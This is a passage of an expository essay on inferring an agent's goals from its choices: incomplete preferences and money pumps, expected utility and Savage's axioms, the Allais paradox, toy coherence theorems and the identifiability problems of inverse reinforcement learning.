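The teacher treats overlapping ranges as level. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and level in English. She ranks Bob and Carol equal because each is clearly better at one subject. Transitivity would then require her to rank Ann above Carol, but she leaves them unranked because their ranges of marks overlap in both subjects.

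Suzumura consistency, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, forbids any chain of weak preferences that leads back to its start through a strict preference, as GARP does. The teacher can leave Ann and Carol unranked, but she cannot rank Carol at least as high as Ann. The condition is weaker than transitivity but stronger than acyclicity, which forbids only cycles in which every preference is strict.

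Suzumura proved that a ranking satisfies the condition exactly when it can be completed into a transitive ranking of every pair without changing its strict preferences. For the tenant, the possible completions without ties are A, A-, B; A, B, A-; and B, A, A-. Each rules out something he does. Under the first, for instance, he would never take B when A is available.

Bradley also proposes a stricter rule for choosing. The agent first eliminates every option that another beats, then eliminates whatever is tied with an eliminated option, and repeats. If the teacher used this rule to award a prize, the teacher would eliminate Bob because Ann beats him, then Carol because she is tied with Bob. With finitely many options, the rule always leaves at least one exactly when the ranking is Suzumura consistent. For a transitive ranking like the tenant's, it leaves the maximal options.

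The example is less convincing if Bob and Carol are not tied. The teacher could just as well say that she cannot compare a better mathematician with a better writer. Her only preference would then be Ann over Bob, and her ranking would be transitive. Suzumura consistency is still a useful minimum, because it does not require an observer to add comparisons the agent may not make.

### Trading A for B and B for A-

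Money-pump arguments can be made against leaving options unranked as well as against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, says that any such argument must show the agent ending up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. He uses these arguments to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness, though he concedes that his argument for continuity is not quite a money pump.

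Suppose the tenant has a lease on A. A landlord offers to swap it for B, and then B for A-. Neither swap goes against his preferences, so he may accept both and end up paying $10 more for the flat he started with. If he tosses a coin whenever he has no preference, this happens a quarter of the time.

The shopper who traded fruit in a circle preferred every fruit she accepted to the one she gave up, so her preferences required the trades that led to her loss. The tenant's preferences allow a loss but do not require it. Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent avoid every money pump of the shopper's kind when no outcome depends on chance, even if they never look ahead. The dispute is therefore about losses like the tenant's.

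The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that the tenant can adopt a policy of never taking anything strictly worse than an option he has already turned down. When he swaps A for B, he turns down A, so he must later refuse A- and keep B, which he does not consider worse than A. The policy does not require him to act against his preferences, because he never preferred A- to B.

Thornley also argues that the policy never requires an agent to choose against a strict preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees its later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and later has to choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy requires it to choose C. That would go against a strict preference only if C were worse than B, and then C would also be worse than A. An agent that foresaw that both later options were worse than A would have kept A.

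Gustafsson's arguments rely on the premise that what it is rational to choose depends only on what the agent can still reach. This rules the policy out, because once the tenant has B, the flat he gave up should not matter, so he may take A-. For cyclic preferences, Gustafsson objects that an agent that sticks to a plan must at some point choose against its own strict preference. But as Thornley says in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents*, the tenant only needs his plan to settle a choice between options he does not rank. Gustafsson's premise therefore seems hard to defend when options are unranked, since ignoring the past would expose the tenant to a loss he can avoid without giving up anything he prefers.

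Thornley makes a wider claim against AI safety researchers who cite "coherence theorems". He says no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid the risk of following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would give the agent something it prefers. The expected utility theorem, which the next section explains, assumes completeness and contains nothing about losses. Thornley seems right about the theorems he examines, but his critics can still argue for completeness from additional premises.

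### Passing up a gain

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell make such an argument in *Why Not Subagents?*. Wentworth had earlier argued that a system that leaves some options unranked could avoid exploitation even though no single score fitted it. A colleague persuaded him that it would still miss gains. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker who defends single scores likewise concedes that resisting money pumps does not guarantee that a single score exists, because the agent must also not pass up free money.

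Wentworth and Lorell imagine themselves sharing a pizza, with a veto each over any trade:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **David's score** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **John's score** | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy correspond to A, A- and B. Suppose they have mushroom and will be offered a trade for anchovy, then a trade of the anchovy for pepperoni. John vetoes the anchovy, so they keep the mushroom, although both would rather have had pepperoni.

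They could avoid this with a contract in which John gives up his veto over swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his over swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The pair would then act on a single ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, each can give up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they have anchovy as often as before, pepperoni more often and mushroom less often.

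The contract can help even if they get only one offer an evening. Suppose that on half their evenings they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If they veto both trades, David's average score is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they accept both, David's is 2.5 and John's is 2.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that this kind of gain is possible whenever one option beats another and a third is unranked against both. If no three options fit this pattern, a single score can represent the preferences by treating unranked options as tied. They conclude that a system with a gap like the tenant's has an incentive to commit to a more complete ranking.

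Thornley replies that the pair lose out because they apply their veto rule to one trade at a time. If they foresaw the offer of pepperoni, they could accept the anchovy without a contract. If they did not foresee it, they would not know they had missed anything and would have no reason to change their preferences. This leaves the case of a far-sighted designer who sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell accept that their model fits this case best and suggest that evolution or AI training could serve as the designer.

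Their argument has other premises that can fail. The members must agree about how likely each offer is, or they may not find probabilities that suit them both. Both kinds of offer must also occur. Commenters on the post add that a contract's drawbacks can outweigh its benefits, and that some trades cannot be reversed, such as one that kills a member. The argument is strongest for a system that makes many small, reversible trades and whose designer can predict them. It gives much less reason to expect people choosing where to live to rank options they had left unranked.

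### When later offers are uncertain

Wentworth objects that even far-sighted agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Suppose the tenant starts with A- and can swap it for B. If he does, there is a 50% chance that he can then swap B for A. Thornley treats accepting B as a gamble between A and B. If the tenant prefers this gamble to A-, he should accept B. If he has no preference between the two, he can keep A- without following a dominated strategy.

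Another participant disagrees. If the tenant keeps A-, then half the time he could have had A instead, and the rest of the time he could have had B, which is no worse than A-. This suggests that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it is better in some cases and never worse. Thornley answers that with gaps this principle produces cycles. For example, let B- be a slightly worse version of B, unranked against A, and consider four gambles on the same coin:

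| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | A | A- |
| **2** | A- | B |
| **3** | B | B- |
| **4** | B- | A |

Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 on heads and unranked against it on tails, so the principle ranks 1 above 2. In the same way, it ranks 2 above 3, 3 above 4, and 4 above 1. An agent that avoids cycles therefore cannot follow the principle.

However, gaps in the agent's ranking do not justify every choice between gambles. Compare a coin toss that gives A on heads and B on tails with one that gives B- on heads and A- on tails. If the agent does not rank A against B-, or B against A-, the results are unranked whichever way the coin lands. But the first gamble gives an even chance of A or B, and the second gives an even chance of slightly worse versions of the same flats. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the agent must prefer the first. A set of scores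 gives the same answer, because the first gamble has the higher average on every score.

Petersen extends the defence of gaps to agents that face uncertainty. Under his rule, an agent compares whole plans using Bradley's stricter rule and never follows a plan that was strictly worse than another available earlier. He proves that such an agent avoids the losses and the missed gains under several standard accounts of planning, though some of his results need assumptions about how the probabilities depend on the agent's plans. Uncertainty alone therefore does not force an agent to complete its ranking, but an agent with gaps does need to plan in order to avoid these losses.

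### Whether the gaps survive

An agent that follows Thornley's policy may start to look as if it has a complete ranking. Once the tenant has swapped A for B, he always refuses A-, just as he would if he preferred B. One participant in the discussion argues that any one sequence of such an agent's actions could have come from an agent that maximises a single score. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic says that Petersen's proposal merely completes the preferences at the first step.

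Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have gone to the water. He proves that, in some cases where the agent faces choices it had not foreseen, its past choices can fill only a limited number of the gaps in its ranking. If no new options appear, its past choices fill none of these gaps.

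The critics are right about a single run, but an observer can learn more by restarting the agent from scratch many times. The tenant will always take A over A-, but will sometimes take B over A and sometimes A- over B. Thornley suggests another test using B+, a slightly better version of B. An agent with gaps in its ranking can refuse to pay anything to change its chances of getting A rather than B, or A rather than B+. A single-score maximiser would pay a small enough amount in at least one of these cases, because it cannot be indifferent between A and both versions of B.

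For this test, the observer must distinguish {A-, B} offered afresh from {A-, B} offered after the tenant has given up A. If she treats them as the same menu, his policy will look inconsistent. She should add only the options he has already turned down to the description of each menu, because including his whole past would let her explain any behaviour.

### What to report when only a set fits

The observer should report that no single score fits the agent's choices, and say whether they violate alpha or only beta. If they violate only beta, the agent may have left some options unranked. If they violate alpha, no set of scores can fit a full record of acceptable options. She should also say whether she recorded every option the agent would accept or only one pick per menu, and whether each choice was independent of earlier ones.

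The attributed goal should be the partial ranking on which all the scores agree. For the tenant, that ranking puts A above A- and leaves B unranked against both. The individual scores matter less, because many other sets give the same ranking. The observer should also report how many pairs the set ranks, here one of three, and how many choices she would have to drop to fit a single score instead. If she would have to drop only one in a hundred, a mistake by the agent may explain that choice better than a gap in the ranking.

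She should not average the scores to get a single goal. The tenant's two scores average 2.5 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for A-, so she would wrongly predict that he will always take A over B and B over A-. If she multiplied the second score by ten, it would still rank the options in the same order, but B would then have a higher average than A. She cannot determine from the data how much weight to give each score, so she should predict that he will refuse A- whenever A is available and make no prediction about whether he will choose A or B.

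## Scoring outcomes when the agent chooses only actions

The tenant who picks a flat gets that flat, but many agents control their outcomes less directly. Someone who buys a raffle ticket chooses the ticket, but whether it wins depends on chance. A chess program chooses one move at a time, and the game may end forty moves later. An observer sees only such an agent's actions but usually wants to know how it scores outcomes. To infer those scores from the actions, she has to assume something about how the agent values an action whose outcome is uncertain or distant.

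When chance is involved, an ordinal score is not enough, because the observer can average scores only if the sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with two gambles. One has an even chance of outcomes scored 2 and 4, so it averages 3. The other has an even chance of outcomes scored 0 and 5, so it averages 2.5. If only the order of the scores matters, the observer can raise the 5 to 10, and the second gamble then averages 5 and ranks first.

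### One indifference and four axioms

Suppose an agent is indifferent between $10 for certain and a ticket that pays $20 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The observer gives $0 a score of 0 and $20 a score of 1. If the agent values a ticket at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' scores, the ticket scores 0.6, so $10 must score 0.6 too. The gap between $0 and $10 is then 0.6 and the gap between $10 and $20 is 0.4, so the first gap is 1.5 times the second. If the observer had instead given $0 a score of 1 and $20 a score of 6, $10 would score 4, and the ratio of the gaps would still be 1.5.

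This one indifference also determines a ranking that the dominance order left open. An agent that picked b′ over a and a′ over b could have ranked the four lotteries as b′, a′, b, a or as a′, b′, a, b. Scoring $10 at 0.6 gives average scores of 0.66 for b′, 0.6 for a′, 0.56 for b and 0.5 for a, which is the first ranking. An agent that was indifferent at a 40% chance of $20 would have the second.

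John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 which preferences an observer can score this way. Their theorem has four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, applied to the agent's ranking of lotteries. The other two are about chance:

- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B and otherwise C is at least as good as the same chance of A and otherwise C.

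An agent satisfies all four conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by their expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x), for some score u on the outcomes. Any other score whose expected value gives the same ranking has the form au + b, with a > 0. The theorem assumes that the agent can face every lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries, and that it cares only about the overall probability of each outcome.

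Lottery b′ shows how the proof works. It pays $20 with probability 0.3, $10 with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.1. By continuity, the agent finds some ticket for $20 exactly as good as $10, and here that ticket has a 60% chance of winning. By independence, the agent doesn't mind if the observer replaces the $10 prize with that ticket. The lottery now gives a 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.66 chance of $20 and otherwise nothing. The observer can reduce every lottery to a single chance of $20 in the same way, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance.

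Some people reject continuity because they think no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. This is a fair reply to people who have considered the risk of being hit by a car, but many people who cross the street probably haven't considered it.

The observer also can't tell from the gaps between scores how much more the agent values one prize than another. The agent may score $10 at 0.6 because it has less use for a second $10 or because it dislikes risk, and its choices between lotteries look the same either way. The observer can't compare gaps between agents either, because two people with identical preferences may differ in how much they care about the prizes.

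### The Allais choices

An agent can respect stochastic dominance even if its choices don't maximize the expected value of any utility function. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the agent chooses first between lotteries L1 and L2, then between L3 and L4.

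| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L1** | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| **L2** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| **L3** | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| **L4** | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2 and L3. They take the certain $2,400 when they can have it, but when they will probably win nothing whichever option they choose, they accept a slightly higher risk for a larger prize.

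These choices pass the dominance test, since the ranking L2, L1, L3, L4 fits both of them and never puts a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it. But no score on the prizes fits. Choosing L2 over L1 requires

0.34u($2,400) > 0.01u($0) + 0.33u($2,500),

once the observer subtracts the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 in both lotteries. Choosing L3 over L4 requires the same inequality in the opposite direction, once she subtracts the 66 tickets that pay nothing. The choices violate independence, because the agent changes its mind when she changes only a prize that the two lotteries share.

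She can make the choices fit expected utility by redescribing an outcome. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may feel worse than winning nothing in L3. Suppose she scores $2,500 at 1, $2,400 at 0.96, an ordinary $0 at 0 and the regretted $0 at −1. L2 then has a higher expected score than L1 (0.96 to 0.9536), and L3 has a higher one than L4 (0.33 to 0.3264). This may describe the agent correctly, but it weakens the test, as separating the last apple from the others did.

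Another approach keeps the prizes as they are and changes how the agent uses the probabilities. In rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin developed in the 1980s, the agent transforms the chance of getting each prize or better. Suppose it treats a 99% chance of winning something as 95% but leaves 33%, 34% and 100% alone. With the original scores of 0, 0.96 and 1, L1 is worth 0.33 × 1 + (0.95 − 0.33) × 0.96, or about 0.925, so the agent prefers L2 at 0.96. L3 and L4 are still worth 0.33 and 0.3264, so it prefers L3. A rank-dependent agent always respects first-order stochastic dominance, as long as its transformed chances rise with the real ones.

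It is unclear how often an observer should expect the Allais pattern. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the pattern is fragile. It is likely to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, the middle prize is close to the top one, and each lottery is presented as a plain list of probabilities. It tends to reverse in some other designs. Since Dembo and colleagues found that independence was usually the smaller problem, it seems sensible to test first for a ranking that respects dominance, and to test for expected utility only if the agent comes close to passing.

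### Beliefs and scores together

The lotteries came with stated probabilities, but most actions do not. Someone who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely, or she may hate getting wet. In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how an observer could attribute beliefs and a score together. He treated an action as a list that gives an outcome for each possible state of the world. Walking without an umbrella gives a miserable walk if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. Walking with one gives a comfortable walk either way.

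The observer learns about the agent's beliefs from its bets. If the agent prefers a bet that pays $20 if it rains to one that pays $20 if it stays dry, she infers that it thinks rain is more likely. To get a number, she can compare rain with coin tosses. Suppose the agent is indifferent between the bet on rain and one that pays $20 if a coin lands heads twice in a row. She then infers that it gives rain a probability of 1/4. If the miserable walk scores 0 and the very comfortable one scores 1, going without an umbrella has an expected score of 3/4. An agent that takes the umbrella must therefore score the comfortable walk at 3/4 or more.

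Savage's theorem gives six axioms under which this always works. The agent has a complete and transitive ranking of actions. When two actions have the same outcome in some states, it ignores those states in comparing them, which Savage called the sure-thing principle and which the Allais choices violate. It ranks outcomes the same way whichever state occurs, and the size of the prize doesn't affect which event it would rather bet on. It is not indifferent between all actions. Finally, the states divide finely enough that changing the outcome in a sufficiently unlikely event never reverses a strict preference. The agent then ranks each action f by

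Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

with a single probability function P and a score u whose zero and unit the observer can choose.

The axioms apply to a ranking of every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including some that make no sense. If the agent prefers lemonade to cocoa only in hot weather, the observer has to count "lemonade in hot weather" as an outcome, because otherwise the agent's ranking of drinks depends on the state. But Savage's theorem then requires the agent to rank an action that produces "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day, and no observer can offer the agent that action.

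The unique probability function also depends on an assumption that no bet can test, as Baccelli explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019). Suppose an agent lives by a river and is indifferent between $20 if the river floods and $20 if it doesn't. The observer can explain this in at least two ways, scoring $0 at 0 in both.

| | Chance of a flood | Score of $20 after a flood | Score of $20 with no flood |
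|---|---|---|---|
| **Money matters equally** | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Money matters more after a flood** | 1/3 | 3/2 | 3/4 |

Either bet is worth 1/2 under both explanations. The same holds for every other bet, because multiplying the score in each state by p(s)/q(s) exactly cancels a change in the probability from p(s) to q(s):

p(s)u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)]u(x).

Since both explanations give identical choices, both satisfy all of Savage's axioms. The axiom that the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state excludes the lemonade drinker, but not someone who always wants more money and wants it more after a flood.

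The probability an observer infers from an agent's bets can depend on the currency of the bets. Suppose a crown is worth one dollar if the river floods and two dollars if it doesn't, and the agent's score rises in proportion to dollars. If bets in dollars show that the agent gives a flood a probability of 1/2, an observer who offers bets in crowns will infer 1/3 if she assumes that a crown matters equally to the agent whether or not the river floods.

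Baccelli reports a common view among decision theorists that choices reveal beliefs only if the agent can influence which state occurs. Suppose the agent can lay sandbags to make a flood less likely, and an observer promises it $20 whether or not the river floods. If money matters equally to the agent in both states, the promise gives it no reason to change its mind about the sandbags. If money matters more after a flood, the promise slightly weakens the agent's reason to prevent one. The observer can therefore look for a difference between what the agent does with the promise and without it.

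Baccelli argues that such influence is sufficient but not necessary, and that some alternatives to expected utility are less exposed to the problem. Savage's theorem does not cover the sandbag case, because the sure-thing principle is plausible only if actions don't change the probabilities of the states. Richard Jeffrey's theory allows actions to change these probabilities, but an agent's preferences then generally fit more than one probability function.

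Hausman objected that a score inferred from choices mixes an agent's goals with its beliefs. Savage's method separates the two only on the assumption that an outcome's score does not depend on the state of the world, so an observer who reports the agent's beliefs should also report that assumption.

### Scores on the final state

Actions also differ from outcomes when an agent has to take several steps to reach an outcome. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) deals with the simplest case. At each step the agent sees the current state and picks an action, and the two together fully determine the next state. The process ends at a fixed time T, and the observer scores only the final states.

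She can find the best policy by working backwards. Let V(s, T) be the score of final state s. For earlier times,

V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach from s in one step.

V(s, t) is the best final score that the agent can still get from state s. A policy is optimal if it always moves the agent to an available state with the highest V.

Suppose there are three rooms, and at each step the agent can stay where it is or go to either of the others. If its policy is always to stay, an agent in room 1 on the last step ends there when it could have ended in room 2 or room 3, so room 1 must score at least as high as both. The same reasoning applies to rooms 2 and 3, so all three must have the same score. If its policy is always to go to room 3, room 3 only has to score at least as high as the others. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 for rooms 1, 2 and 3 therefore fit,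 and the observer can attribute a preference for room 3 to the agent.

Giving every final state the same score fits any policy, like the flat score for fruit. The theorem describes the policies that only equal scores fit. Suppose the policy moves to A from one state when B is available, and to B from another state at the same time step when A is available. Then A and B must have the same V, so the final states that the policy reaches from them must have the same score. These equalities can form chains, and if the chains link every final state, only equal scores fit. Otherwise, the observer can group the final states that must have equal scores, use the remaining choices to order the groups, and number them from lowest to highest.

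In the three rooms, passing this test is weak evidence of a goal. The agent can make its last move in 27 ways, because it has three possible destinations from each of three rooms. Only the six ways that send it to a different room from each starting point force all the scores to be equal, so a policy chosen at random would pass more than three times in four. The earlier moves provide no evidence, because the agent can still reach any room on its last move.

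Earlier moves matter more if the agent can't reach every room in one move. For example, the three rooms could be scored 1, 2 and 3 and placed in a row, so that the agent can move only one room at a time.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Final score** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **V with one move left** | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **V with two moves left** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With two moves left in room 1, the agent can reach room 3 only by going to room 2 at once. Suppose it instead waits and then goes to room 2, but would go from room 2 to room 3 if it had one move left there. By waiting, it ended in room 2 when it could have ended in room 3, yet from room 2 it would choose room 3 over staying. The two rooms must therefore have the same score. No single move was a mistake, and the observer can find the conflict only by following each move to the final room. She also has to start the agent in different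 rooms, because one run doesn't show what it would have done elsewhere.

The theorem extends to nearly optimal agents, which may choose a state whose V is up to ε below the best available. When the agent can reach any room, a policy of always staying is then consistent with room scores that differ by at most ε. Scores from 0 to 100 would fit this policy only if the agent were willing to lose 100 points on a single move. The observer should compare ε with the range of scores, because rescaling the scores can make any error look small. Errors can also add up, so an agent that loses up to ε on each of ten moves may finish 10ε below the best score.

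### Rewards along the way

The result no longer holds if the observer may also reward individual steps. Suppose the final scores are 1, 2 and 3, and she adds a reward of 3 for every step on which the agent stays put. Moving can raise its final score by at most 2, so staying is now the best policy from every room. She can make any policy optimal this way by giving the action it chooses at each step a reward large enough to outweigh everything that comes later. Such rewards only restate what the agent did, like the score that Shah constructed for every history.

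Wentworth and Lorell accept that any behaviour maximises something, but say that coherence is about maximising a score over particular things. They compare this with electric fields. Someone who can place charges anywhere can produce any field, but far fewer fields are possible in empty space. In their theorem, the steps before the end correspond to empty space. An observer can allow rewards at a few steps and still test the steps between them.

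The result also becomes trivial if she includes the whole history in each state, so that "room 3" becomes "room 3, reached from room 1". No two routes end in the same state, so she can fit any policy by giving the highest score to wherever it leads from each starting point. When a reader raised this, the authors agreed that the theorem then rules out no policy. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a related post by Wentworth, pointed out that language models are usually described this way, with each state being all the text so far and each action adding to it. Two different texts never become the same text, so any language model counts as coherent.

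In practice, an observer usually can't tell all the routes apart, so some of them do meet in her description. But the result then depends on what she can measure or decides to record, as it did for the diner and the weather.

### Checking stored values

An observer who can look inside an agent may find the V numbers themselves. Wentworth compares them to a cache, a store of results that a program keeps so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. A program that calculates Fibonacci numbers adds the previous two to get the next. If its cache contains 3, 5 and 11 in a row, an observer can tell that something is wrong without seeing the rest of the cache, because 3 + 5 is 8.

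He then describes a ten-turn game in which a player changes a whole number between 0 and 99. On each turn the player can double the number if it is a multiple of 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. A move that doesn't apply or would take the number out of range leaves it unchanged. Each number has its own score, and the player gets the score of the last one. From 23, the player can get to 23, 25, 22 or 70. If the cached values of these for the next turn are 40, 55, 38 and 61, the cached value of 23 for this turn should be 61, the highest of the four. If it is 80 instead, the cache is inconsistent.

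Whatever the final scores are, the value of 23 must equal the highest value among those four numbers on the next turn, so the observer can make this check without knowing the scores. AI researchers call this condition a Bellman equation. It depends on the rules of the game, so she can apply it to an agent whose goal she is still trying to find. Many programs learn such values by trial and error, and Wentworth thinks people do something similar. He suggests people can pick up wrong values from one another, for example by coming to care about spreading an idea that serves none of their goals.

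*Coherence of Caches and Agents* goes a little too far in claiming that a system which violates these equations cannot maximise any score on end states. Suppose every value for turn 5 is twice what it should be. The equations fail between turns 4 and 5 and between turns 5 and 6, but the player still picks the best number each time, because doubling all the values on one turn doesn't change their order. A violation shows that the stored numbers are not the final scores the agent can reach. To find out whether the agent's choices maximise a final score, the observer must check whether any consistent set of values would produce them.

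Wentworth's example of choices that fail is a cycle like the fruit shopper's, in which an agent swaps a cookie for a carrot, the carrot for a pizza and the pizza for a cookie. No values fit if the agent breaks ties at random, and only equal values fit if it can break ties in any way. Tolerating errors lets the values differ more than in the three rooms example, because the agent never compares all three foods at once. With a tolerance of 1, values of 2 for the cookie, 1 for the carrot and 0 for the pizza fit, because the first two swaps each lose only 1 and the third gains 2.

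### What the toy theorem assumes

One critic objected that the toy theorem assumes most of what a coherence theorem should prove. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from preferences and derive a score, whereas Wentworth and Lorell start from a score on final states. Wentworth and Lorell replied that this was deliberate. They use the score to express the idea that something is steering a distant part of the world, then ask which policies could be doing the steering. The critic accepted this and withdrew the objection.

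The assumption is also weaker than it looks. Without chance, only the order of the final scores matters, so the agent only has to rank every final state. The tenant in the previous section doesn't meet even this requirement, because he preferred A to A- but ranked neither against B. Depending on where he starts, he might end with B when he could have had A, with A- when he could have had B, and with A when he could have had A-. The theorem would then allow only equal scores for all three, even though he cares about the rent.

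The same critic doubted that restricting scores to distant outcomes narrows the choice of scoring function, since everything an agent does has some distant effect, and an observer could describe the distant state so that this effect scores highest. The authors replied that they need only a notion of distance in space and time. But the critic seems right that the observer must decide in advance how to describe the final states, as with any other options.

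Some agents care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also wants to act with honour. Suppose he turns down a dishonest deal that would clear his debts, and later pays them off when he can do so honestly. An observer who scores only final states has to give being in debt and being out of debt the same score, so she would conclude that Bob doesn't care about clearing his debts, even though he is working hard to repay them. The authors reply that their theorem applies only where the goal attaches no value to the steps themselves, which would exclude any step that tests Bob's honesty.

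Wentworth and Lorell concede that uncertainty about hidden states "completely destroys the proof", because the agent can't choose according to the value of a state it can't identify. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and an agent that can't see inside always opens the left one. Sometimes it gets the prize when it could have got nothing, and sometimes it gets nothing when it could have got the prize. An observer who assumes the agent can see where the prize is has to score the two outcomes equally, and so mistakes ignorance for indifference. Wentworth and Lorell would like a version of the proof that derives the agent's beliefs along with its score. An observer using one would face Baccelli's problem again, since she could explain the same choices by changing the beliefs and the score together.

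## Choosing among the many scores that fit

Even a long record of actions usually fits many scores, including the one that rates everything equally, so an observer who wants to attribute a single goal has to choose among them. Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. It involves looking for a reward that would explain a given policy, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal and proposed ways to pick one. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and giving an artificial agent a reward that makes it behave well.

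### The rewards that fit a policy

Suppose a cleaning robot works in a hall and a kitchen. At each step it either stays or goes to the other room. It gets a reward of R(H) for a step that ends in the hall and R(K) for one that ends in the kitchen. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ = 0.9. The robot always goes to the kitchen and stays there.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's result. A policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

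(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each state. P_a is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state under action a, P_π is the same table for the observed policy, and I is the table for always staying put. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the total reward from arriving in each state and then following the policy. For the robot, this is 10R(K) in the kitchen and R(H) + 9R(K) in the hall. The condition requires the observed action to lead to at least as high a total as any alternative. In both rooms the observed action leads to the kitchen and the alternative leads to the hall, so

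10R(K) ≥ R(H) + 9R(K), or simply R(K) ≥ R(H).

Zero reward in both rooms satisfies this condition, as zero reward everywhere does for any policy in any environment. Amin and Singh point out that no algorithm can fully solve this problem. A robot that is indifferent between the rooms may do anything, including what a robot that prefers the kitchen would do. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore sometimes mistake a real preference for indifference.

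Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from its alternatives. In the version Amin and Singh describe, the observer adds up how far the observed action beats the best alternative in each state, then subtracts a penalty λ for large rewards. For the robot, she maximises

2(R(K) − R(H)) − λ(|R(K)| + |R(H)|).

If rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and λ is below 2, she infers R(K) = 1 and R(H) = 0. If λ is above 2, she again infers zero reward. The rule gives a definite answer, but the robot's behavior doesn't show that it prefers the kitchen as strongly as the bounds allow.

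In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with the agent's actions to give each reward a probability, which shows how uncertain the observer still is. But if two rewards predict the same actions, their relative probabilities depend only on the observer's prior, because the data can't change them.

### What behaviour cannot separate

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) determines which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. The simplest example is two rewards that differ only in scale, since the unit of a reward is as arbitrary as the unit of a score on lottery prizes.

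More possibilities open up if the reward can depend on the move as well as on the room. The robot's policy is optimal under each of these rewards:

| | Enter kitchen | Stay in kitchen | Leave kitchen | Stay in hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady pay** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Entry bonus** | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| **Large bonus** | 28 | −2 | −30 | 0 |

With the steady reward, the robot gains on every step it spends in the kitchen. With the entry bonus, it gains once when it enters and loses that gain if it leaves. With the large bonus, it loses a little on each step it stays after entering. Under all three, going from the hall to the kitchen and staying there is worth 10 in total.

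These rewards differ by potential shaping. The observer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The hall always has potential 0, while the kitchen has potential 10 for the entry bonus and 30 for the large bonus. Moving to s′ adds γΦ(s′), and the next step subtracts Φ(s′), discounted by a further factor of γ. These two terms cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

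The observer also learns little about places the agent never visits. Suppose the hall leads to a cellar that the robot never enters. If the robot gets 1 for each step it spends in the kitchen, a step in the cellar could be worth −1,000 or 0.9, but not more than 1, because the robot would then do better to stay in the cellar. If the cellar is locked, a step there could be worth any amount.

When chance affects the result of an action, behaviour depends only on the average reward. A pigeon pecks a lever that delivers corn or wheat with equal probability. Its pecking fits a reward of 1 for each grain, but it also fits rewards of 5 for corn and −3 for wheat, which also average 1.

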